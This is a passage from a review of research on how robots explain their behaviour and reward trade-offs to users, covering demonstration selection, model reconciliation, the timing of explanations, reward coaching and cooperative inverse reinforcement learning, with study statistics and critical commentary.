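The best selector assumed that viewers reject candidates outright and judge by physical distance. It produced significantly better scores than the selector that assumed perfect inference (p = 0.025). But most of the other approximate models barely improved on perfect inference, and the researchers chose the best selector using the same data they tested it on, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. The number of examples barely correlated with performance (r = 0.03), which suggests that showing too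 few wasn't the perfect-inference selector's main problem.

They then compared the best selector with eight randomly chosen situations, shown to another 28 people. The selected examples led to higher scores, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). Random situations stand in for what a passenger would see anyway, so the experiment did not establish that choosing examples works better than just riding in the car.

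The likely reason, the researchers found, was that people who had seen the car use one strategy but never its opposite tended to think it always used the one they had seen. If they had seen it merge in front of another car but never behind, they did worse on tests of merging behind than if they had seen neither. So Huang and colleagues changed the selector to add examples of any strategy it had left out. In a follow-up with 53 more people, this version beat the random examples (p = 0.049), while random examples with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). A p-value so close to 0.05, after several comparisons, is weak support for the new selector.

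It is still worth designing explanations to prevent the mistake the researchers found. For the coffee robot, route E gives the lower limit and also corrects the impression that the robot always takes the careful-looking route.

### Contradicting what the viewer expects

A half-space constraint comes from comparing the route the robot took with one it rejected. In a room with hundreds of possible paths, the robot has to work out which rejected paths the viewer has in mind. The standard method takes the robot's path, changes one action, and continues as well as possible from there. Lee and colleagues point out that this can produce a path that avoids one patch of mud and then drives through another. No single set of weights would lead to such a path, so a viewer is unlikely to think of it.

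One proposal is to choose examples based on the paths that the viewer would actually expect. In its example, a delivery robot counts crossing mud as equal to three extra moves. The robot first shows that it will make a two-move detour around mud. The viewer learns that the robot prefers to avoid mud, but not how strongly, and may well expect it to make a four-move detour too. The robot should therefore show a scene where avoiding the mud would take four extra moves, and drive straight through it. This surprises the viewer and shows that the robot counts crossing mud as no worse than four extra moves.

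To find such scenes, the robot samples sets of weights that the viewer might currently believe it uses. For each scene it could show, it works out the path that each set would predict and turns the differences from its real path into constraints. It shows the scene that would most narrow the range of weights the viewer might still believe, updates its estimate of the viewer's beliefs, and repeats. Lee and colleagues also tried introducing features in stages. The robot would first show how it trades mud against distance, then battery charging against distance, and then all three together.

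The same calculation can estimate how hard a test question is by finding the share of the viewer's possible beliefs that would lead to the right answer. In the second room, the coffee robot takes route C, which it would do only with a weight above 0.375. After a viewer has seen only route B, 31% of the remaining range of weights is above 0.375. After they have also seen route E, 69% is, so the question is much easier.

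Lee and colleagues tested these ideas with 216 people, who learned about robots in three small grid worlds. The researchers told participants the features but not the weights, and showed the mud and other objects as abstract shapes so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants then drew the path they expected the robot to take in new scenes. The difficulty estimate worked well. Participants found the best path in 86% of the tests it rated easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

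On hard tests, people who had seen the surprising demonstrations were right 44% of the time, compared with 37% for people who had seen demonstrations from the standard method (p = 0.048). On easy tests, the first group did worse, at 83% against 90% (p = 0.002). Overall, the groups did not differ significantly, and the surprising demonstrations took more mental effort.

Among people who saw surprising demonstrations, the loss on easy tests came entirely from those who were shown all the features at once. They scored 75%, while those who were shown the features in stages scored 91%, as high as any group. Staging had no significant effect on average, so this is only a hint, and combining surprise with staging required the most effort. But it makes sense that a surprising example would confuse someone who hasn't yet grasped which features are involved.

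Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis on this research, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, reports a similar problem in an earlier study. Participants rated demonstrations as less informative when they contained more information by the area measure. A robot that always shows the highest-scoring example may therefore be teaching too fast for the user.

### Testing the viewer along the way

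A robot that shows a fixed set of demonstrations cannot slow down for a viewer who has fallen behind. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) added tests during the teaching so that the robot could check what the person had understood.

One robot divides its reward function into lessons, such as the limits on its penalty for mud. After the demonstrations for a lesson, it asks the user to predict its path in a scene that looks quite different from those demonstrated. If the prediction is wrong, the robot shows the right path beside it, gives one more demonstration aimed at the mistake, and sets another test. If the user fails again, the robot gives only tests and corrections until the user gets one right.

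To choose suitable demonstrations, the robot tracks the user's beliefs with a *particle filter*. This is a large collection of guesses, or particles, each of which is one set of weights that the user might have in mind, along with a score for how plausible it is. The robot updates the collection in several ways:

- After a demonstration, guesses that satisfy its half-space constraints stay equally plausible. Guesses that violate one become exponentially less plausible the further they are from the boundary.
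- After a wrong answer, the robot favours the guesses that would have led to that answer, because the filter represents what the user believes and not what is true.
- When a few guesses hold most of the plausibility, the robot draws a new set that concentrates on them.
- When an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses, the robot resets the filter.

Earlier versions assumed exact inference and permanently eliminated weights, so they could not sensibly handle a user who failed a test on something the user had supposedly learned.

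Suppose the coffee robot has shown routes B and E, and infers that the user probably puts w between 0.3 and 0.545. It asks about the second room, and the user predicts route D. That prediction fits only weights below 0.375, so the robot narrows its range to between 0.3 and 0.375. It tells the user that it would take route C, then looks for a scene where a weight of about 0.35 would lead to different behaviour from its own weight. A scene that only ruled out weights above 0.6 would be little help, because the user probably already puts w lower than that.

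Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people and analysed data from 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. The second also took tests and received corrections, and the third got the complete loop, with extra demonstrations and tests. They kept the median number of demonstrations and tests the same in every group, at 11 for an easier task and 22 for a harder one.

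*Regret* is how much less reward the user's predicted path would earn than the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the complete loop. The complete loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), and most of that reduction came from the harder task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

This is better evidence for adaptive teaching than the 2022 results, but weak evidence for the particle filter itself. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. People in the complete loop also practised predicting paths, the skill the final test measured, and received corrections when they went wrong. To isolate the filter's effect, a study would have to compare extra demonstrations chosen by the filter with the same number chosen at random.

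Despite the improvement, participants rated their understanding of the robot no higher with the complete loop (p = 0.41). On the harder task, people who received tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations rated the teaching less usable than people who had no tests did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Several of them wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, so a robot that tests its users should be ready to help when they fail.

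Narayan (2025) built on this work in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, using two techniques from school mathematics. One group of learners predicted the robot's path as before, and a second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path that earlier learners had often drawn, then explained the error and corrected it. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned a day or so later for a second test.

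The groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Between the two tests, the explaining groups got slightly better and the control group got slightly worse, which Narayan takes as a sign that explaining helps people remember. That is possible, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret), and one group had only eight people left. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need between 20 and 40 people per group.

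In a paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein also model what the user currently believes about the agent's reward, and choose demonstrations accordingly.

### Whether viewers infer weights or copy actions

All these methods assume that people estimate the robot's weights from what they see, then work out what a robot with those weights would do. But people might instead predict that the robot will do whatever it did in the most similar situation they have seen. To teach people who predict this way, a robot should show them a good spread of typical situations, even if these reveal little about its trade-offs.

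Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues tested this with 147 people in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). Some watched an agent move around a grid of coloured squares. Others watched an agent choose drugs for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements. In each case, half the participants saw examples selected for someone who infers rewards, and half saw examples selected for someone who copies. All participants then predicted the agent's actions in new situations and described how they had made their predictions.

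In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying and one person described inferring a goal. People also made more correct predictions there with examples selected for copiers (45%) than with the other set (33%), while guessing would give 25%. In the grid, 27% described inferring rewards and 15% described copying, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Accuracy in the grid was about the same with both sets of examples (38% and 37%), but it varied with how people reasoned. Those who inferred rewards got 66% right, and those who copied got 27%.

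Narayan's learners, who also worked with grids, give the assumption more support. Of the 25 people who had to explain themselves, 15 talked mostly about costs and rewards, and only two mostly copied. One wrote of "testing my theory of green's value". The people who reasoned about rewards did better than most of the others, although this may be because stronger learners tend to reason this way.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that people infer rewards when they can see where each action leads. Most people can easily trace another path through a grid, but few can work out how a drug would change six blood measurements. A robot crossing a room is more like the grid example. Yet many viewers in the driving study mistook a single kind of merge for a general rule, even though they could see exactly where the car was going.

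People may also reason about rewards using the wrong features. Some of Lage and colleagues' participants decided the agent in the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. A user who thinks the coffee robot likes walls would need a demonstration that separates walls from clearance. None of the half-space constraints above would prompt the robot to give one, because they cover only the features the robot has.

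### When showing works better than telling

Stating a robot's criteria can be more precise than showing them through examples. Two carefully chosen scenes narrow the coffee robot's weight on speed only to between 0.3 and 0.545, while one sentence can state that it is 0.5. But Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that people may struggle to predict the robot's path from a list of numbers, which is a reason to show examples.

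The most direct comparisons come from people teaching other people. In a game by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, a learner had eight seconds to collect objects whose value depended on their colour and shape. A teacher who knew the values then either sent messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. The researchers analysed 164 pairs. Half of the experiment's conditions hid the colours and shapes from the teacher, with these results:

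| Teaching method | Mean score when the teacher sees colours and shapes | Mean score when the teacher does not |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without teaching also averaged 59, so messages didn't help once the teacher could no longer describe what the learner saw. Demonstrations worked as well as before.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, varied how complicated the rule was. Among 208 pairs, messages taught the rules more accurately than demonstrations, and their advantage grew with the rule's complexity. People who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one. A second experiment with 284 pairs confirmed that hiding the features from the teacher harms teaching by message much more than teaching by demonstration. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via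 language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulated agents, with demonstrations ahead on easy tasks and language improving as tasks got harder.

A robot therefore has more reason to describe its criteria in words when the user shares its vocabulary and the trade-offs are complicated, and to demonstrate them when a feature has no name. For example, the coffee robot may keep its distance from a kind of clutter it has no word for, and the user can still watch it keep away.

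But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to showing. In the second experiment of 2023, 75% of the demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score, and the teachers could not choose which level to replay. A robot that selects scenes that reveal its criteria might convey complicated ones better than these teachers did.

*From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries of an agent's behaviour with video highlights. Participants had to say whether a summary described an agent that pursues its goal, one that is short-sighted, or one that acts at random. Researchers need a more demanding test to compare the two methods, because someone could pass this one without knowing how an agent weighs one criterion against another.

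Lee's thesis also compares demonstrations with direct explanations of rewards, and concludes that the best teaching method probably depends on the domain. In a real home, the difficulty of finding good scenes matters too. The coffee robot cannot rearrange the furniture to create a choice that would show whether a weight is 0.35 or 0.5, so it would probably have to show such scenes on a screen, as the driving and grid-world studies did.

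## Correcting a user's mistaken picture of the robot

A demonstration can teach a user the robot's weights only if the user and the robot agree about everything else in the scene. If the coffee robot goes the long way round because someone has left boxes in the corridor, a user who doesn't know about the boxes may reasonably conclude that the robot avoids corridors. More demonstrations could easily strengthen that belief, but one remark about the boxes would remove it.

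### What the user can be wrong about

A user's mistake may concern the facts, the robot's criteria or the task, and each calls for a different correction:

- *The facts the robot acts on.* The user thinks the corridor is clear, or that the robot has noticed a cup when it hasn't.
- *The robot's criteria.* The user knows the room as well as the robot does, but thinks its weight on speed is 0.1 when it is 0.5, and so expects route D where the robot takes route C.
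- *What the task itself rewards.* The user is doing part of the job and doesn't know one of its rules, for example that a cup left on the piano counts as a failure. This mistake affects what the user does, as well as what the user expects of the robot.

A robot can make a user's confusion worse by correcting the wrong mistake. If the user doesn't know about the boxes, hearing that the weight on speed is 0.5 won't help, and may even make the robot's longer route harder to understand.

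### Model reconciliation

The best-developed method for correcting factual mistakes comes from research on automated planning. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticised earlier planners for explaining plans only in terms of the planner's own model of the world, as though the user shared it. It proposed *model reconciliation*, which changes the user's mental model just enough for the plan to make sense in it.

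In their formal version, a model M consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects. C(π, M) is the total cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan doesn't reach the goal. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M.

Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the user's. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model:

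C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R)

The plan needs explaining if the user's model contains a cheaper one, so that C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H). An explanation E is a set of changes to the user's model, and M_H + E is the model that results. The explanation is *complete* if the robot's plan is optimal there too:

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

This standard is demanding because the user must see that the plan would work and also have no reason left to prefer another one.

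Each change adds or removes one small statement, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", and must bring the user's model closer to the robot's. The robot therefore can't persuade the user with a statement it believes is false, although it could still mislead by leaving things out. An explanation that lists every difference between the models is always complete, but it may take a long time and make the relevant fact hard to find. A *minimally complete* explanation is a complete one with as few changes as possible.

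### A blocked corridor and a low battery

Suppose the user thinks the corridor costs 5 and the detour costs 8. The robot knows two things that the user doesn't: the corridor is blocked, and its own battery is low, though not too low for the detour. This is how the user's model would look after each possible explanation:

| What the robot mentions | Corridor | Detour | Best plan in the user's model |
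|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | Corridor |
| Low battery | 5 | 8 | Corridor |
| Blocked corridor | Impossible | 8 | Detour |
| Both | Impossible | 8 | Detour |

Only the blocked corridor makes the detour optimal, so the robot needs to mention only that. The robot's battery is also low, which is important for its operation but doesn't explain the detour. A user who heard only about the battery would have even more reason to expect the shorter route.

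A program finds this answer by searching through possible versions of the user's model. It starts with the user's current model and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal in it. If not, it checks every version with one change, then every version with two, and so on, until it finds one where the plan is optimal. Because it checks versions with fewer changes first, no smaller explanation can exist. To save time, it first tries changes that involve either the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best, and leaves others for later, such as a change to the cost of the lift, which neither plan uses.

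If the battery were too low for the detour, no plan would work, and the user's mistake would be thinking the robot could do the job at all. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends model reconciliation to such cases in systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities like battery charge. The explanation uses an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. Here, removing either the boxes or the battery problem would give the robot a route, so the set contains both and the robot would have to mention both.

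### Explanations that later facts can undo

A minimally complete explanation may stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why Fetch tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room.

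Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough for Fetch's plan to make sense. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will look wrong because Fetch seems to have left out a step.

An explanation is *monotonic* if it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the user later discovers. It is *minimally monotonic* if no monotonic explanation is shorter. One such explanation for Fetch is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Another, equally short, is that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

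To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program works backwards from the robot's model, looking for the largest set of facts it can leave out such that the plan stays optimal no matter which of them the user knows. The explanation must include all the other facts. For a robot that works with the same person every day, a longer explanation is probably worth it, since the robot won't have to explain the same plan again.

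How much these methods shorten an explanation depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues tested them on standard planning problems after randomly deleting parts of the simulated user's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the user's model and the robot's, the minimally complete explanations needed two or three changes and the minimally monotonic ones needed three to five. In package-delivery problems with five differences, even the minimally complete explanations needed four or five changes.

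The search is also slow, because every check requires solving a planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The researchers tried replacing the check with quicker tests, but in two of the delivery problems these produced incomplete explanations, with three changes where the smallest complete explanation had five.

The same framework can correct mistakes about criteria. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) defines it for models that may differ in their reward functions as well as in what the actions do. If a user thinks the coffee robot's weight on speed is 0.1, telling them it is 0.5 makes route C optimal in their model. This corrects what the user expects the robot to do, but it doesn't change the robot's weight if the user disagrees with it.

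### Whether people can use the corrections

The formal definition assumes that users can work out the best plan once they have the right facts. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in a mock search-and-rescue mission, described in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, and its human commander outside has an old one that leaves out some of the rubble.

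In the first of two studies, 22 students played the robot, and each explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve students only had to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as they could, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People therefore seem to give such explanations when they have a reason to be brief, but not by default. Many students also added written comments, and some compared the costs of the alternatives, so map changes alone may not have seemed enough to them.

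In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. They often did so even when the explanation covered only the plan's actions, which in some maps was not enough to prove the plan optimal.

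This evidence is encouraging but limited. When the robot gave a complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored well. The researchers also didn't compare these judgements with those of people without access to explanations, so the study can't show how many misunderstandings the explanations removed.

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by doing what the user expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats conforming to expectations and changing them as the two basic options for an agent with a model of its user. In the 2018 study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 map changes to explain. Plans that already looked optimal on the commander's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, nearly three times as high. A compromise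 had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change. Even when the robot did what they expected, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time, presumably because they couldn't be sure they had read the map correctly.

### When the robot does not know what the user thinks

The 2017 paper on model reconciliation assumed that the robot has a copy of the user's mental model, but robots rarely have one. If the coffee robot wrongly assumes that the user knows about the boxes, it will conclude that there is nothing to explain. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) makes this criticism and reviews several attempts to relax the 2017 paper's assumption.

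A robot can plan for several models the user might hold and choose an explanation that works for all of them. Suppose Ann thinks the corridor is open. Ben knows that boxes block it and thinks he can get round faster through the courtyard, but the gate there is locked. If the robot doesn't know which of them it is talking to, it can mention both the boxes and the gate. The same explanation also works when it is talking to both of them at once.

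The drawback, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, is that the robot must either say a great deal to cover every possibility or ask the user a lot of questions. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) refines the idea by giving each possible set of user beliefs a probability. In principle, a robot could then address likely misunderstandings and leave unlikely ones until they come up.

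The robot can also infer what the user believes from the user's question. Someone who asks "why didn't you take the corridor?" almost certainly thinks the corridor was available. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* describes a 2018 method that estimates the user's model from the alternative the user proposes.

Another approach learns which messages change people's expectations, without a model of the user's beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that sometimes leaves its route to visit a docking station. It goes there to recharge and to have fragile boxes inspected. A new employee who sees the detour could be missing any of several facts.

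The robot has a stock of messages it could give. It shows people short pieces of its behaviour after different combinations of messages, and they mark each step as making sense or not. From these answers, a program learns a function L that predicts whether a step will make sense to someone who has heard a set of messages m. L is 1 if it will and 0 if it won't. To explain a piece of behaviour, the robot then looks for the set that minimises:

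cost of giving m + α × (number of steps for which L = 0)

The number α sets how much talking it is worth to clear up one puzzling step.

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 people online to watch the warehouse robot and dropped seven who found nothing puzzling before any explanation. The function learned from the other 38 scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of training. A score this high is easier to get if most of the robot's steps puzzle nobody.

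The program predicted that telling people fragile boxes need inspection at the station would be enough to explain the detour. The formal method would also have told them that this box was fragile, but they could work that out for themselves. A learned predictor can use such inferences to keep explanations shorter than the supposed minimum. However, it depends on earlier users being similar to the new one, and all of these participants had read the same instructions and taken the same short test. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't require the messages to be true.

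The robot can also find out how the user's model differs from its own by talking to the user. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, describe a dialogue in which the robot proposes a plan and some corrections to the user's model. The user can accept the proposal, reply that some of the corrections are unnecessary, explain why the plan seems impossible, or offer a more efficient plan. The robot learns something about the user's model from each reply and revises its proposal.

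In one example, block A is sitting on block B, and the robot has to put B on A. The robot proposes four steps. The user objects that the robot only needs one step, putting B on A. This shows the robot that the user has forgotten that it must be holding a block to stack it. Once corrected, the user suggests picking up B and stacking it, which shows that the user also doesn't realise that the robot can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. After one more correction, the user accepts the plan.

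The user still has a wrong belief about how the robot takes one block off another, but neither side notices because it doesn't affect this task. It would come up in a later task, when the user proposes a plan that depends on it. Spreading corrections over a long collaboration in this way seems sensible, as long as the first task that exposes the mistake isn't dangerous.

Dung and Son assume that both parties are truthful, share a vocabulary and never misunderstand each other. They wrote a program to play both the user and the robot, but a real user may not be able to say why a plan looks wrong. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets users question and challenge the robot's reasons until they understand the decision. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues included human participants in their evaluation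 and describe the results as promising.

### When to speak

A robot that explained every action would quickly become annoying. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, the 2025 survey about a kitchen robot, proposes that robots explain actions that surprise people. In one scene, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The cups are on a table near the robot, but it goes to the dishwasher first.

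The 33 participants each considered three to six such scenes and rated their surprise from 1 to 5. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). Under the fitted model, about 42% of people who were not at all surprised wanted one, compared with about 89% of those in the middle of the scale. The analysis appears to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, but the trend is strong.

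Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

| Content of the explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

The best explanation of the kitchen scene is that the dishwasher door is closed, so the robot is going to open it first. Naming the overall goal helps little, since the user gave the robot that goal. The longer lists mention the closed door, but the user has to pick it out from the other items.

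The researchers give the robot a list of the actions a user would expect to follow each action, so it can detect surprising ones. Before carrying out a plan, the robot checks every pair of consecutive actions. If the second isn't on the list for the first, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the list so it won't explain the same pair again. It can keep a separate list for each user. To build an explanation, the robot collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and the larger plans that this one serves. It then finds the next action that will change one of those conditions. Here the condition is that the door is closed, and the action is opening it.

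This is easy to add to an existing robot, but it's a very rough model of what a user expects. If the coffee robot explains a detour on Monday, it will treat detours as expected from then on. On Tuesday the boxes may be gone and the detour may have a different cause, but the robot won't explain it. So far the researchers have only run the method in a simulated household.

A more serious problem is that some mistaken users aren't surprised. A user who is wrong about the coffee robot's weights may still expect route B, and will have no questions until the robot reaches a room where the mistake matters. A robot that can predict which rooms these are should correct the user before entering one.

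The robot can also give an explanation in parts over time. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents methods that give each part just before the user needs it to understand the robot's next action. In the strictest version, later parts must not make the robot's earlier actions look wrong.

The researchers tested this with a simulated Mars rover. Participants solved spatial puzzles while supervising the rover, and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were random. The researchers also left some facts, such as the rover's limited storage, out of the instructions so that several sensible actions would look odd. They recruited 150 people and analysed data from 94.

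People who heard the whole explanation at the start judged 80% of the actions correctly. With the three spread-out versions, the figure was 85% to 87%, and people reported a lower workload. When the explanation was split at random points, the figure was only 75%. The timing of each part therefore matters, and shorter messages are not enough by themselves.

The improvement was mainly a drop in false alarms. On average, people flagged 7.3 actions after the full explanation and about five with the spread-out versions, when only two were questionable. But the researchers had discarded responses that failed to identify the two random actions, so the study is poor evidence on whether well-timed explanations also lead people to overlook real mistakes.

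### Correcting a person's idea of the task

A person working on a task with a robot may act on a wrong idea of what the task rewards. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, developed a robot that looks for such mistakes and corrects them. The robot assumes that people choose sensibly given what they know, so it treats a poor choice as a sign that the person is missing part of the reward function.

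Suppose a task gives 10 points for reaching one corner of a grid and 100 for reaching another. A person who heads for the smaller prize probably doesn't know about the larger one. The robot goes through these steps:

1. It divides the reward function into components and works out how a person would act who knew each possible combination of them.
2. It compares these predictions with what the person has done so far, and estimates which components the person knows.
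3. It simulates how the person will carry on, and then how they would carry on if they knew one more component. It does this for each missing component and picks the one that raises the total reward most.
4. It decides whether the benefit of mentioning that component is worth the interruption. If so, it fills in a template that names the person's action, the failure it will lead to and the reason.

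With this method, the robot offers corrections without being asked, but it must know the true reward function. A function with n components has 2^n combinations of them, so twenty components would give over a million. The method also checks only for rewards the person is missing, so it would not detect that someone was pursuing a reward that doesn't exist.

Tabrez and colleagues tested the robot with 26 people recruited at a university. Each played a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm called Sawyer on a six-by-six board. No colour could appear twice in the same row or in touching squares, even diagonally. The person and the robot filled in the board from opposite sides and met in the middle, so an early move could prevent them from completing the board much later in the game. When someone was about to make such a move, the robot interrupted. It told both groups that the move would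 lead to failure, but told only one group which rule would eventually be broken.

When the robot warned against a bad move without giving a reason, eight out of ten games ended early because the person made the move anyway, compared with two out of ten when it gave a reason. The remaining six people made no mistakes and received no warnings. The researchers had expected unexplained warnings to slow people down, not to fail, so this comparison was not planned. Still, the difference is large, and a Fisher exact test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.02. People also rated the robot more helpful when it gave reasons (p < 0.009), but not significantly more intelligent (p = 0.225).

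It's less clear whether the robot corrected anyone's idea of the reward. The researchers had taught all participants the rules and checked their understanding with test puzzles before the game began. Participants had probably missed a consequence several moves ahead. Their comments suggest that the reason mattered because it made the warning believable: one wrote that Sawyer "was not giving me the reasons why the move was wrong". Sanneman and Shah noted that the study's questionnaire covered the robot's helpfulness, sociability and intelligence, and that no comprehensive measure of people's understanding of rewards existed at the time. To test this directly, researchers would have to leave a rule out of the instructions and check afterwards whether people had learned it.

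Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, addressed how to word an explanation. In their example, a visitor is trying to leave a burning building. "There's a fire near Conference Room 3" is accurate but useless if the visitor doesn't know where that room is. Saying that the north half of the building is on fire is less accurate, but it leads the visitor the right way.

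Their program simulates the person's likely route and finds the places on it where the person would run into danger. It then chooses the set of simple statements that covers all of those places with the lowest total penalty, where a statement's penalty might be its length. It adds a large penalty for any statement that also covers the safe route, since that would warn people away from the exit. The chosen statement may describe some safe rooms as burning. That seems acceptable in an evacuation, but it gives the person a less accurate picture of the building than a precise statement would have.

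### When the robot may be the one that is wrong

All these methods assume that when the user's model differs from the robot's, the user is wrong. But robots often misread their surroundings, and accurately explaining a false belief doesn't complete the task. The wheelchair-mounted arm that Besch and colleagues described in 2026 therefore lets the user correct the robot. It also doesn't need a complete model of the user, because it works out the disagreement from the user's question.

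When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object in the question and checks them against the robot's own records. It looks for one of five situations:

- The robot doesn't know this type of object.
- It knows the type but hasn't found one in the scene.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action but thinks that some precondition is missing.
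- There is no disagreement, and the robot can do what the user wants.

For example, the robot may say that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open. The user can accept this or reply that the drawer is closed, in which case the robot overwrites its belief. If the robot has failed to notice an object, it uses the same model, which can also interpret images, to look for the object through its camera, and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't work, the user can steer the robot's gripper to the object to show where it is. Users can't correct the robot this way when it has never learned an object or action, because teaching the robot a new one usually takes an expert.

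Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded situations. It correctly explained every failure to find an object and 79% of the missing preconditions, and 78% of its recovery suggestions were correct. A model given only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse on all three.

Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from the names in the robot's records. The robot listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as an Ikea bag. A short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy from 79% to 92%. This fix takes little work, but someone has to notice which names cause errors.

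When the user and the robot disagree, the system accepts the user's version. If the user insists that there is a mug on the table and the camera shows none, the robot still adds the mug to its records. This is reasonable when the user is sitting in front of the table, but less so for facts that the robot can sense better than the user, such as whether a pan is hot. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so it is not known how often people correct a robot that was right. The corrections cover only objects and actions, and the researchers leave disagreements about goals to future work.

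## Inferring a user's values from accepted and rejected proposals

A user who understands the coffee robot's weights may still disagree with them. The robot then has to change its weights, which requires information from the user.

The easiest feedback for a user to give is a yes or no to a plan the robot proposes. Each answer alone provides little information, and a robot that keeps asking becomes a nuisance, so it should learn as much as it can from every reply. One way is to take into account that the user is trying to help it learn.

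### A game in which only the user knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes inferring a person's values as a game between the person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it by watching what the person does. It should help satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should try to get coffee for them, not for itself.

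Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do a task as efficiently as they can, as though nobody were learning from them. In the cooperative game, they often have a reason to act differently. In one example of the game, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes the person is working alone would learn from this only that staples are worth more than paperclips. If it started with no idea of the person's preference, it would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person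 loses 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.1 from what the robot then makes.

The person teaches the robot because a better-informed robot earns more for both players, though the game has no separate reward for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to behave less efficiently than they could in order to communicate what they want.

### Literal and pragmatic readings

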